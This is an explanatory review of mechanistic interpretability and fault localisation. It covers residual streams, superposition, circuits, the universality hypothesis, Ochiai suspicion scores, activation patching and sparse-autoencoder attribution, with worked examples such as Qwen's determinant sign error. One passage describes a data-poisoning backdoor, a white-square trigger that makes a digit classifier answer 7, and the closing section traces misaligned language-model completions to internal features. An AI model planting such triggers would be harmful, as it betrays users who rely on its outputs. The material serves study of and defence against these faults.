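# Locating faults inside neural networks, and whether the locations hold across training runs

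## Components, circuits and training runs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers set by training, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that someone wrote. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. When a network makes a mistake, there is therefore no line of code to trace it to. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal workings of networks, looks instead for the parts of the network that produced the mistake.

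In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) describe a sign error made by Qwen-2.5-72B, an open language model from Alibaba. They asked the model for the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, a number computed from the matrix's sixteen entries. The model used the standard method, which combines four terms under alternating signs, but it wrote a minus before the third term where the method requires a plus. That term therefore contributed +120 instead of −120. All the other steps were correct, and the model answered 323 instead of 83.

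A mistake like this raises three questions. Which part of the network produced the minus sign? If the developer retrained the model from scratch, would the part that does this job be in the same place? And could anyone have found it by inspecting the network before the model got a determinant wrong? Agarwal and colleagues answer the first question fairly firmly for this case. They trace the sign to a few layers near the end of the network. To understand that answer, and why the other two questions are harder, we need to know what the parts of a network are.

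### Inside a language model

A network contains weights, which are numbers set by training, and activations, which are intermediate numbers that the network computes from a particular input. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) with the actual next token, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A neuron, the smallest unit researchers usually single out, computes its activation by multiplying the numbers it receives by its weights, adding the products and passing the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero.

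The difference matters when looking for a fault. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports tests in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, was asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model answered wrongly every time when the question was in its chat format, and correctly every time when the same question was in a plain question-and-answer layout. The weights were the same both times and only the activations differed, so it would be odd to call the weights faulty without saying for which inputs.

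Most current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer in a way that makes its parts easy to separate. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each token and carries from the first layer to the last. Every layer takes the current total as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back. In a model with L layers, the final total for a token is

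x_final = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where x_0 is the starting vector and a and m are the outputs of the two halves of each layer, the attention heads and the MLP. The residual stream does no computing of its own. In small models it is a few hundred numbers wide, in large ones tens of thousands, and GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 layers adding to it.

An attention head takes information from the residual stream of one token and adds it to the residual stream of another, which is how a word early in a paragraph can affect the prediction at the end. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Llama-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) describes switching these heads off one at a time while the model did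 two-digit arithmetic. For 976 of them, accuracy fell by 2% or less, but switching off a single head in layer 17 lowered it from 74.8% to 53.4%. Results like that encourage researchers to speak of a capability as having a location, though the rest of the network was still running and still needed.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of neurons that processes each token separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. MLPs produced the wrong minus sign. In Qwen-2.5-72B, Agarwal and colleagues trace it mainly to the MLPs in layers 75 and 78.

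After the last layer, the model converts the final total into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and a token that leads another by 2 logits is about seven times as probable. For the determinant, the relevant quantity is the gap between the logit of the sign that the model wrote and the logit of the other sign. Because the final total is a sum, the gap is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step near the end. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each layer contributed to the minus sign or against it, at least for the contributions that reach the output directly.

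### Features and circuits

The architecture defines a network's heads, neurons and layers, but training may have divided the work differently. In *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks that gave the field much of its vocabulary, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether these shared some subtle look and found that they did not. The neuron responds separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts. They call such neurons polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a language-model neuron that might respond to city names, date formats and fragments of programming code.

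For this reason, researchers often use the feature rather than the neuron as their unit of analysis. A layer's activations can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input or output, such as "this text is in French". The direction may run along one neuron's axis or combine hundreds of them. When several features are active at once, their directions add.

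In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied why features may not correspond to individual neurons, using networks small enough to understand completely. They trained a network to store five features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, since activating one feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too, but the effect is small if features seldom occur together. Large networks have far more room for superposition than this small one, because the number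 of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n, while only n directions can be exactly at right angles.

The paper itself says it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because neurons would also respond to unrelated things if features merely failed to line up with them, even in a network with more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. Olah and colleagues report one suggestive case from a real image network, in which a neuron in one layer detects cars and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. If language models do this widely, a repair that alters one neuron will disturb several unrelated abilities, and rare features will be the hardest to isolate because they are likely to share neurons.

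A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the original model's activations to separate overlapping features. One half converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, and the other half rebuilds the vector from that list. Training penalises both bad reconstructions and lists with many non-zero entries, so only a few entries are active for any given input. Each entry has its own direction in the original model's activations, and researchers hope that each direction is a feature. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues these entries, includes one from layer 21 of Llama-3.1-8B labelled "references to biblical texts and verses". A language model wrote that label, which describes the text that activates the entry but not what the rest of the model does with it.

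Features and components work together. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, their car detector connects to window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part. For language models, "circuit" usually means a small set of components, with the connections between them, that reproduces most of a model's performance on one task.

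The best-known circuit of this type is the induction circuit, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found in very small transformers. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Quill" and, a page later, "Ada" again. At the first mention, a head in an early layer records in the residual stream of "Quill" that the preceding token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer uses this information to attend to "Quill" and raises the logit of "Quill". Because the second head depends on the output of the first, these heads develop only in models with at least two layers of attention. Researchers find such circuits mostly through activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input to see whether the output changes, and attribution, which estimates each component's contribution from gradients.

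The sign error also involves several interacting parts. According to Agarwal and colleagues, layers 75 and 78 of Qwen-2.5-72B push towards a minus whichever sign is correct. Layer 77 pushes the other way, most strongly when the model writes a plus. The model errs when the push towards minus goes unopposed. The measurements don't show whether to attribute the fault to layer 78 or to layer 77's failure to counter it.

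### Training again, and training further

Everything so far describes a single trained model. Training starts from random weights and presents the data in random order. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines both. If a developer keeps the same code, data and settings and changes only the seed, training produces a second model with the same architecture but different weights.

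van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, made a collection of such models for research. It covers five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs at each size, all on the same English text collection. Changing the seed alters more than the sequence of the documents here. The software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length passages, so two runs see the same text cut and joined differently. The collection stops at 410 million weights because of the cost of computing. Qwen-2.5-72B is about 175 times larger, and few researchers could answer the second question about its minus sign in the direct way, by training it again and looking.

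Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the position of a head within its layer is arbitrary. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add, so swapping heads 3 and 7, along with their weights, would not change what the model computes. There is therefore no reason to expect the head that matters in one run to have the same number in another. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and add to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A direction found in one model therefore can't be assumed to have the same meaning in another. Layers, however, act in order, so "in the last quarter of the network" means the same thing in different runs, and a claim of that form could hold across them.

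Fine-tuning avoids this difficulty because it starts from the weights of an existing model, the base model, and trains them further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Developers use it to turn a model that merely continues text into a chat assistant. Layer 78 of the chat model began as layer 78 of the base model, so one can subtract the old weights from the new to see what changed. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two versions of Qwen and found that the push towards minus at layer 78 was already present in the base model. Their comparison covers only one model and a small set of completions, but it indicates that the chat model inherited the push from the base model. It does not show whether a Qwen trained from a different seed would have the same push at layer 78, since its weights would not come from the same base model.

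### The universality hypothesis

Whether separately trained networks develop the same internal parts is an older question, but most researchers now discuss it in the form that Olah and colleagues gave it. They made three claims that they labelled speculative, and this was the last: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called this universality and thought it likely to be true. Their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, was that a couple of simple detectors recurred across several image networks.

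They also said that better evidence would require establishing what several features are, showing that the same features form in many models, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Finding neurons in two networks that tend to be active on the same images is not enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would respond similarly to most images and still be different features.

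Universality mattered to Olah and colleagues because it affects how researchers can study neural networks. If it holds strongly, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features, identifying each one once and recognising it in every later model. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a handful of socially important models, each from scratch, and hope that developers stop replacing them every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer between models and others do not.

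If the layers behind Qwen's minus sign have counterparts in other models, and researchers can recognise those counterparts by their weights or activations, then a developer who saw a failure in one model would know what to look for in the next before that model failed. Without such counterparts, the findings about layers 75, 77 and 78 would apply only to Qwen-2.5-72B and perhaps to the models fine-tuned from it, and a developer who trained a replacement from a new seed would have to search again.

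## What counts as a fault in a trained network

Whether the fault lies in layer 78 of Qwen for pushing towards a minus, or in layer 77 for not counteracting this, depends on what each layer is supposed to do. In ordinary software, someone has usually settled that. A routine for sorting names has a specification that states what it should return for any list, and a line is faulty if it makes the routine violate the specification. Developers can also specify what a network should output, if only by collecting labelled examples, but nobody specifies what an individual layer should do.

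The word "error" can also refer to a failure, a fault or the cause of a fault. Suppose a developer sets the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, too high. Many neurons end up dead, meaning they output zero for every input, and the finished network reads a handwritten 4 as a 9. The misreading is the failure, and the dead neurons are the internal fault responsible for it. The learning rate caused the fault but isn't part of the finished network. Dead neurons can also come from badly chosen starting weights or from a large negative constant added to each neuron's sum. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) list dead neurons as one of eight typical symptoms, each with several possible causes. They also point out that a misclassification doesn't necessarily mean there is a bug, because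 nobody can guarantee that a network will classify every input correctly.

### Two accounts of function

Philosophers of biology have a similar problem, since nobody wrote a specification for the heart either. They want to be able to say that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, and that a diseased heart malfunctions.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argues that what a part does can help explain how the whole system behaves, but can't explain why the part is there unless someone put it there for that purpose. He imagines a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when a building collapsed, and that local people have used as a sundial for centuries. Its function is to cast a shadow that tells the time, but that is not why it is there. On his causal-role account, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system, according to an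 adequate analysis of that capacity. The heart's function is to pump in an analysis of circulation, but could be to thump in an analysis of how doctors diagnose patients with a stethoscope.

Researchers who report a circuit make much the same type of claim. When they call something an induction head, they describe its contribution to the model's capacity to continue repeated text, and they don't need to know how the head came to do this. Cummins gives the example of his left kidney, which has the function of removing waste from his blood, although he would manage without it as long as the right one worked. Similarly, if researchers ablate a head and the model performs just as well, the head may still have a function that another head duplicates.

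Malfunction is harder to explain on Cummins's account. A part has a function only if it can perform it, so a heart that can't pump has no pumping function to fail at. A defender can reply that capability depends on conditions. A failing heart may pump well enough with medication but not without it, and the circulation still depends on its pumping. This reply fits some network failures fairly well. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared 9.8 with 9.11 correctly in a plain layout but wrongly in its chat format, so whatever performs the comparison can do it under some conditions. But someone still has to decide which conditions are normal.

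The selected-effect account bases its standard for malfunction on a thing's history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed theories of this type around natural selection. Millikan calls such functions "proper functions". Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the heart's function. The thumping sound is not a function, because it never helped an animal survive. A heart that can't pump is malfunctioning because its history still gives it the function of pumping.

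The accounts can be compatible. Millikan (2021) thinks it is worth asking what each notion of function is useful for, but pointless to argue over which analysis is correct. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that selected functions help physiologists explain how a body operates, even though these functions lack the relevant causal efficacy.

### A component shaped by gradient descent

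The algorithm that adjusts the weights during training is called gradient descent. The size and direction of each adjustment depend on how the loss, a measure of prediction error, changes with that weight:

new weight = old weight − η × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

where η is the learning rate. The final value of a weight therefore depends on the effects that its earlier values had on the loss. That is roughly the history that Wright's account requires.

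Gradient descent resembles natural selection only loosely. It repeatedly alters all the weights of a single network together, whereas natural selection acts on a population whose members reproduce at different rates. The architecture's designers chose to include heads, and training determined only what each head does. Some philosophers in the selected-effect tradition extend their account of function to processes that merely resemble natural selection, so we will grant that gradient descent is one such process.

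A component's function is then whatever it did that lowered the loss. In a language model, the loss measures how well the model predicted its training text, not whether the text or the model's answers are correct. Suppose minus signs are more common than plus signs at the relevant points in mathematical text. A layer that favours minus signs would then lower the loss on average. It would be doing what training selected it to do even when it contributes to a wrong determinant. Nobody has shown that Qwen's layer 78 has this history. If it does, the selected-effect account implies that the layer is working properly.

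The causal-role account is easier to apply because it needs no record of training, but it gives no reason to prefer one capacity to another. The layer's push towards minus contributes both to Qwen's capacity to get some determinants right and to its tendency to get others wrong, and an analysis of either would assign the layer a function.

So neither account can identify a fault from the network alone. Researchers instead take a behaviour the developer wanted as the standard, look for components that contribute to departures from it, and call those components faulty. This is reasonable, but it makes "layer 78 is faulty" shorthand for a claim about a layer, a task and a range of inputs. If the task changes, the label may have to change even though the weights stay the same.

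### Suspicion scores for neurons

Software engineers had been ranking lines of code by suspicion long before anyone applied the idea to networks. In spectrum-based fault localisation, they run a set of tests, record which lines each test executes, and look for lines whose execution coincides with failure. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, transferred this method to neurons. They treat a neuron as "executed" when its activation exceeds a threshold. One of the formulas they borrowed is the Ochiai score:

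score = AF / √((AF + NF) × (AF + AP))

AF is the number of failing tests in which the neuron is active, NF the number of failing tests in which it is inactive, and AP the number of passing tests in which it is active. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only if the neuron is active in every failing test and in no passing one.

Suppose a network fails 10 of 100 tests. Neuron A is active in 8 of the 10 failing tests and 10 of the 90 passing tests, so its score is 8/√(10 × 18), or 0.60. Neuron B is active in all 10 failing tests but also in 60 of the passing ones, so its score is 10/√(10 × 70), or 0.38. Neuron A ranks higher, even though it was inactive in two of the failures, because its activity is a better sign of failure.

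A high score is only a sign of a fault. If neuron A detects smudged handwriting, and smudged digits are hard to read, the neuron will be active in most failures without contributing to any of them. The score also misses faults of omission. A neuron that should correct a mistake but stays inactive in every failing test scores 0, however much its inactivity matters, so if layer 77 is the faulty part of Qwen, a score of this type would not find it. The analogy with lines of code is also imperfect. A program may run only some of its lines on a given input, but a network computes every neuron on every input, and in Eniser and colleagues' networks a neuron below zero still passes on a small signal.

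Eniser and colleagues had no neurons that they knew to be faulty, so they tested their rankings indirectly. They took images that a network classified correctly and changed the pixels by at most 10% of their range to increase the activations of the most suspicious neurons. They took any resulting misclassifications as evidence that their suspicions were right. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen neurons, spread similarly across the layers. They used six small networks, three for handwritten digits and three for colour photographs, with between 18,680 and 1,250,858 weights.

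On the digit networks, accuracy on the altered images fell to between 13% and 23% with ten neurons chosen by the Ochiai score, against 75% to 87% with random neurons. The difference was much smaller on the largest photograph network, where accuracy was 88% with ten neurons chosen by Ochiai and 91% with ten random ones. Another formula, D*, did no better than random selection on the photograph networks. On the largest of them, it placed most of its suspects in early layers, whereas a third formula, Tarantula, did not, so the formulas disagreed about where the suspicious neurons were as well as how suspicious they were. Even the good results show only that the chosen neurons strongly influence the output when their activation is increased. Eniser and colleagues conclude that these neurons' weights are insufficiently trained, but the results don't establish this, because a neuron that matters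 a great deal to correct answers could have the same effect.

Hashemifar and colleagues object that DeepFault needs an arbitrary activation threshold and ignores how a disturbance in one neuron spreads to others. They score whole pathways through the network instead, and report a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. Like DeepFault, they evaluate their suspects by constructing inputs that activate them, so the higher rate does not show whether the suspects are faulty.

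In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) tried to supply the missing specification. They recorded which neurons in one layer were on and which were off for correctly classified images, and extracted a typical pattern for each class. When the network misclassifies an image, they suspect the neurons that differ from the pattern for the correct class. In a small example with two neurons in the layer, correctly classified inputs of class 0 turn on only the second neuron, while a misclassified input turns on both. Changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 turns the first neuron off and corrects the classification.

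The inferred specification does not catch every misclassification. In the next example, another misclassified input produces the same on-and-off pattern as a correctly classified one, so no neuron in the layer deviates from the specification, and the repair has to change a weight in the last layer. The specification describes what usually happens when the network succeeds, so an unusual but sound way of recognising a digit would count as a deviation. On ordinary test images, repairs guided by these patterns raised accuracy by at most 0.20 percentage points, from 96.34%, so there is little evidence that the patterns identify what makes a network fail in general.

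### Mistakes in the training program

Much of the research on "deep learning fault localisation" looks for mistakes in the program that builds and trains the network, rather than for faulty neurons. These mistakes, which are causes in the terms used above, include an unsuitable learning rate, a wrong loss function or too few passes through the data. A mistake in the program affects every training run, whereas a neuron with a high Ochiai score belongs to one trained network.

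Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, compared four tools of this type on 22 faulty programs. Thirteen were made by automatically inserting one mistake into a program that worked well. The other nine contained real mistakes that programmers had reported online, and were the only ones from a collection of 58 that had been reliably reproduced in an earlier study. The best tool, DeepFD, trains the suspect network 20 times and looks for signs of a mistake in how training proceeds. It identified 31% of the known mistakes on average. Neuralint, which inspects the program without training anything, had the highest precision (the proportion of reported mistakes that were correct), at 0.23.

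Some of the answers counted as wrong turned out to be defensible. For each faulty program, Humbatova and colleagues spent up to 48 hours changing one setting after another. They trained each variant ten times and kept those that did at least as well as the known repair. On average, they found 69 alternative repairs for an inserted mistake and 28 for a real one. One small digit classifier, whose only known mistake was the choice of its starting weights, had 240. When they also accepted these alternatives as correct, DeepFD's recall, the share of mistakes it found, rose to 0.61 and its precision to about 0.4. Neuralint's recall rose from 0.22 to 0.39.

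Part of that rise is automatic, because the new figure uses each tool's best match among all the accepted answers. DeepFD also recognises only five types of mistake, and it named three or four of them for 12 of the 13 inserted mistakes, so a match was fairly likely. Still, if a fault is whatever one must change to restore good performance, most of these programs had no single fault, contrary to a common assumption. A tool that names something other than the original mistake may have found an equally good repair. There is no obvious reason to expect fewer alternative repairs among the weights of a trained network, which far outnumber the settings of a training program.

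### Hard cases

Language models that write working programs still sometimes close the wrong number of parentheses. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied this error in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. Each model had to complete a short line of code in which a number stood inside one to four nested calls, so the correct next token was a group of one to four closing parentheses. All seven models were right every time when the answer was one or two parentheses, but the four GPT-2 models were wrong every time when it was four.

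The researchers converted the output of each head and neuron into logits as if the model had computed nothing else. They classed a component as implementing a sound mechanism if it favoured the correct group over the other three at least 70% of the time in more than one version of the task. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, 34 reached 70% in some version and only one, head 0 of layer 30, did so in all four. That head was right almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the whole model, but its test was easier because it only had to rank four tokens. Most of the other components were indiscriminate. For example, a neuron in layer 19 raises the logits of three and four parentheses together.

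Rai and colleagues suspected that the models had sound mechanisms but that unreliable ones outweighed them. They tested this by multiplying the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. With up to 60 heads amplified, every model reached roughly 100% on every version of the task, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. The change did little harm elsewhere. With 20 heads amplified, CodeLlama's score on HumanEval, a test of general programming, fell from 30.48% to 29.87%, and Llama2-7b's rose from 11.58% to 17.07%.

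This is good evidence that the right answer was already present inside GPT-2 XL but too weak to determine the output. It is weaker evidence about the components the researchers call faulty, because they amplified the reliable heads and left the unreliable ones alone. A head that is bad at parentheses may be essential to something else. The researchers also warn that their artificial examples may exaggerate the benefit, and that adding up separate contributions may miss components that suppress noise. In Pythia-6.9b, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. The fault in these models seems to lie in the relative strength of many components rather than in a single broken one.

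A network may also lack a capability entirely. When Rai and colleagues applied the same method to arithmetic, Pythia-6.9b's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.41% to 34.66%, but GPT-2 XL got every addition wrong both before and after. Perhaps GPT-2 XL never learned to add numbers in this form, so there was nothing to amplify. If so, its size or training caused the failures, and there is no faulty component to find. But one unsuccessful intervention doesn't prove this. The method also failed for GPT-2 Small on four parentheses, even though the model has a head that is accurate at that task, and the researchers could not say why.

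Conversely, a failure can have a location even though nothing there is broken. Suppose a model's training text repeats a popular misconception thousands of times. The components that retrieve the misconception lowered the loss whenever the model predicted such a passage, and when the model repeats it to a user, they are doing what they were trained to do. Researchers might be able to locate these components, but a method that looks for badly trained or atypical neurons probably wouldn't flag them. Disabling them could also damage correct answers. The layers behind Qwen's wrong minus sign, for example, also write correct ones. The developer's complaint is about the training text, or the decision to reward the model for predicting it.

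A backdoor is a failure that an attacker causes deliberately. Usman and colleagues added a white square to the corner of 600 training images of digits, and the trained network classified digits marked with the square as a 7. Its accuracy was 98.63% on ordinary images and 10.38% on marked ones. Unlike in the other cases, the mechanism exists because it serves a purpose, the attacker's, although training determined which neurons would serve it. The repair based on typical patterns in an inner layer improved accuracy on marked images by only 1.81 percentage points. Adjusting the last layer, where the method treats the output neuron for each digit as the suspect, raised it to 55.94% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 3.11 points. Both repairs required marked images that the network had misclassified. A developer without any could still calculate Ochiai scores from ordinary test images,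 but the failures behind those scores would be unrelated to the white square.

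## How a behaviour is traced to internal components

A high Ochiai score means that a neuron tends to be active when a network fails, but the neuron may not contribute to the failure. To tell whether it does, researchers need some idea of what the output would have been without the neuron. They can sometimes work this out from values the model has already computed. Otherwise they have to alter the neuron and rerun the model, or use gradients to estimate the effect of altering it.

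### Direct contributions to a logit

The cheapest method relies on the final residual stream being a sum. The model has a fixed output vector u for every token in its vocabulary. It computes a token's logit as the dot product of u and the final total, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. One can take the same dot product with the output of a single head or MLP. If a layer adds m to the residual stream just before Qwen writes the wrong sign, its contribution is

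contribution = m · (u_minus − u_plus)

A result of 1.5 would mean the layer multiplied the odds of a minus over a plus by about 4.5, ignoring the rescaling step and any effect on later layers. One run of the model gives this number for every component.

Measuring only a component's direct contribution leaves out its effects through later layers, which can be a serious omission. In the induction circuit, the early head adds its record to the residual stream of "Quill", but the model makes its prediction at the second "Ada". The early head's direct contribution is therefore roughly zero, although the circuit can't work without it.

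Researchers also compare a feature's direction with the tokens' output vectors to see which tokens the feature promotes. This technique, called the logit lens, helps them name the feature.

### Ablation

Ablation also measures indirect effects, because the researcher removes a component's contribution and lets the rest of the model run. This takes at least one extra run for every component tested. The researcher can set the component's activation to zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. Zero is the simplest choice, but if the component's output is normally far from zero, later layers will receive input unlike any they received in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn that the choice of replacement value can change which circuit researchers find for the same model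 and task.

A fall in accuracy after removing a component means little without a comparison, since removing almost any part of a small network may do some damage. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a model with 51 million weights on simple stories. Some training passages stated a secret code and asked for it later. Xu identified four heads in the first layer that seemed to retrieve the code. Setting their outputs to zero reduced accuracy from about 96% to about 20%. Removing four other heads from the same layer, or ten random heads from later layers, had no effect.

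Layers differ in how much they affect the output, so without the comparison within the same layer, the result might show only that the first layer is easy to damage. Xu also recommends removing all the heads in the layer, to see how much of the layer's total effect the chosen heads account for. Even with these controls, ablation can miss a component if another one does the same work, as in Cummins's example of the left kidney.

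### Activation patching

Ablation removes everything a component contributes, including effects unrelated to the behaviour. Activation patching avoids this by taking the replacement activation from a carefully chosen second input, so that the patch changes only what differs between the two inputs.

The procedure has three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the original text and the researcher stores all the activations. In the altered run, the model processes a version that lacks the information of interest. For the induction circuit, the clean text could contain "Ada Quill" and later "Ada", while the altered text has "Eve Quill" and later "Ada", so nothing in it links "Ada" to "Quill". In the patched run, the researcher runs one of the two texts again but replaces a single component's activation with its activation from the other text.

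Suppose the logit of "Quill" leads that of another surname by 5 in the clean run and by 1 in the altered run. The researcher runs the clean text with the early head's activation from the altered run, and the lead falls to 2. The head accounts for 3 of the 4 points of difference. This test, called noising, shows whether the component is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, the researcher uses denoising, which runs the altered text with the head's clean activation and measures how much of the lead returns.

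Noising and denoising can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the information alone, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the lead. If the model needs both heads, noising either one destroys the lead, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. A researcher who ran only one of the tests could therefore overlook an important head.

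The choice of the second text also affects which components patching identifies. Replacing "Ada" with "Eve" isolates the match between the names, while replacing the whole sentence with one about the weather would also implicate components that handle grammar or topic. The two texts normally have to line up token by token, which makes patching awkward for failures such as Llama's wrong comparison of 9.8 with 9.11, where the chat format adds tokens missing from the plain one.

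After the clean and altered runs, testing each component takes one more run. Llama-7B has 1,056 heads and MLPs, so testing them all on one pair of texts is feasible. This produces a list of components, but researchers who want a circuit also need to know which components affect which others. For this they can use path patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains as changing only what passes along one path in the network.

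### Automated circuit discovery

Any component can affect any later one through the residual stream. Llama-7B therefore has about 541,000 possible connections between heads and MLPs, too many to test by hand, not counting those from the input or to the output.

ACDC, an algorithm for automatic circuit discovery published in 2023, starts with all the model's connections. It patches each in turn and removes those whose effect on the output falls below a chosen threshold. Each test requires a run of the model. The result depends on the threshold and on how the researcher measures a change in output. Bayat Makou and colleagues obtained different circuits from repeated extractions on the same task, so the result can also vary when both stay the same.

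Edge attribution patching replaces most of this testing with an estimate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the formula for a single component:

score = (activation on altered text − activation on clean text) · gradient

The gradient describes how much the chosen measure, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, would change if each number in the activation increased slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the difference in activations between the two runs estimates the effect of patching. For a connection, the estimate multiplies the difference in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients during training, are enough to score every connection.

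Attribution scores can be poor estimates of the effects of patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares the two for the same connections, on a task of completing a program's documentation. The scores explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects, and on average they made a connection look about twice as important as it was. The paper still ranks the method above ACDC. Attribution is therefore a reasonable way to choose which connections to test, but the size of an individual score is not a reliable measurement of a connection's effect.

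The estimate fails most clearly when a component is saturated, meaning so active that a little more or less activity makes no difference. For example, a sigmoid is an S-shaped function that flattens out near 0 and near 1. At an input of 6, its output is 0.998 and its slope is about 0.0025. Multiplying the slope by 6 predicts that lowering the input to 0 would reduce the output by 0.015, but the output actually falls by 0.498, to 0.5. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) notes that this effect often leaves circuits "broken", with important intermediate parts missing.

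*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) proposed a remedy called EAP-IG, which combines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It averages gradients at several points on a straight line between the two inputs, instead of taking the gradient at one point. In the sigmoid example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points predicts a reduction of 0.498, which is correct to three decimal places. The estimate is less exact in real networks, because EAP-IG moves the input vectors along a straight line, and activations deep in the network may not follow one. Using m points takes about m times as long as using one.

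According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for methods of this type. Researchers usually evaluate a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking how closely the remaining model reproduces the original outputs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) observes that the same measure of closeness can be used to calculate the attribution scores, so that the method optimises directly for the test. That should improve test results, but it doesn't make the test more informative.

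Most of these methods were developed on small, artificial tasks that the models perform correctly, so *Beyond Patching* and its predecessors mainly explain successes. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) instead applies EAP-IG to a failure. It searches for the connections responsible for language models' tendency to overstate their confidence in their answers.

### Attribution for features

A head or an MLP may take part in many unrelated behaviours, so a developer might prefer to trace a failure to features. Sparse autoencoders make this possible in principle, but they also leave far more candidates to test. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how OpenAI handles the larger number. Their autoencoders typically have two million entries, usually called latents, so testing each one on a single completion would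 take two million runs.

Let a be the model's activation vector in a middle layer at one token of the prompt, and let d be the direction of a latent. The dot product a · d measures how strongly the activation points along d. Let ā be the average activation over a large collection of prompts. To remove the latent's contribution, one replaces a · d with its average, ā · d, and measures how much the loss L on the model's completion changes. L is higher when the completion is less probable, so if removing the latent's contribution raises L, the latent was helping to produce the completion.

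For a small step, the change in a function is approximately its slope times the size of the step. The step here is ā · d − a · d, or −(a − ā) · d. The slope is g · d, where g is the gradient of L with respect to a. Therefore

change in L ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

One backward pass gives g, and each latent then costs only two dot products.

Suppose a model sometimes gives a harmful answer and sometimes a good one to the same prompt. At one token of the prompt, a latent's activation is 3 above its average. This excess is the same for both answers because activations on the prompt don't depend on what the model writes afterwards. For the harmful answer, g · d is −0.4, so strengthening the direction would lower the loss and make this answer more probable. The score is −(−0.4) × 3 = +1.2. For the good answer, g · d is +0.1, so the score is −0.1 × 3 = −0.3. The difference between the scores is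 1.5.

If the estimates were exact and L were the negative log-probability of the whole answer, removing the direction would multiply the probability of the harmful answer by 0.30 and that of the good answer by 1.35. The odds of the harmful answer over the good one would fall by a factor of about 4.5.

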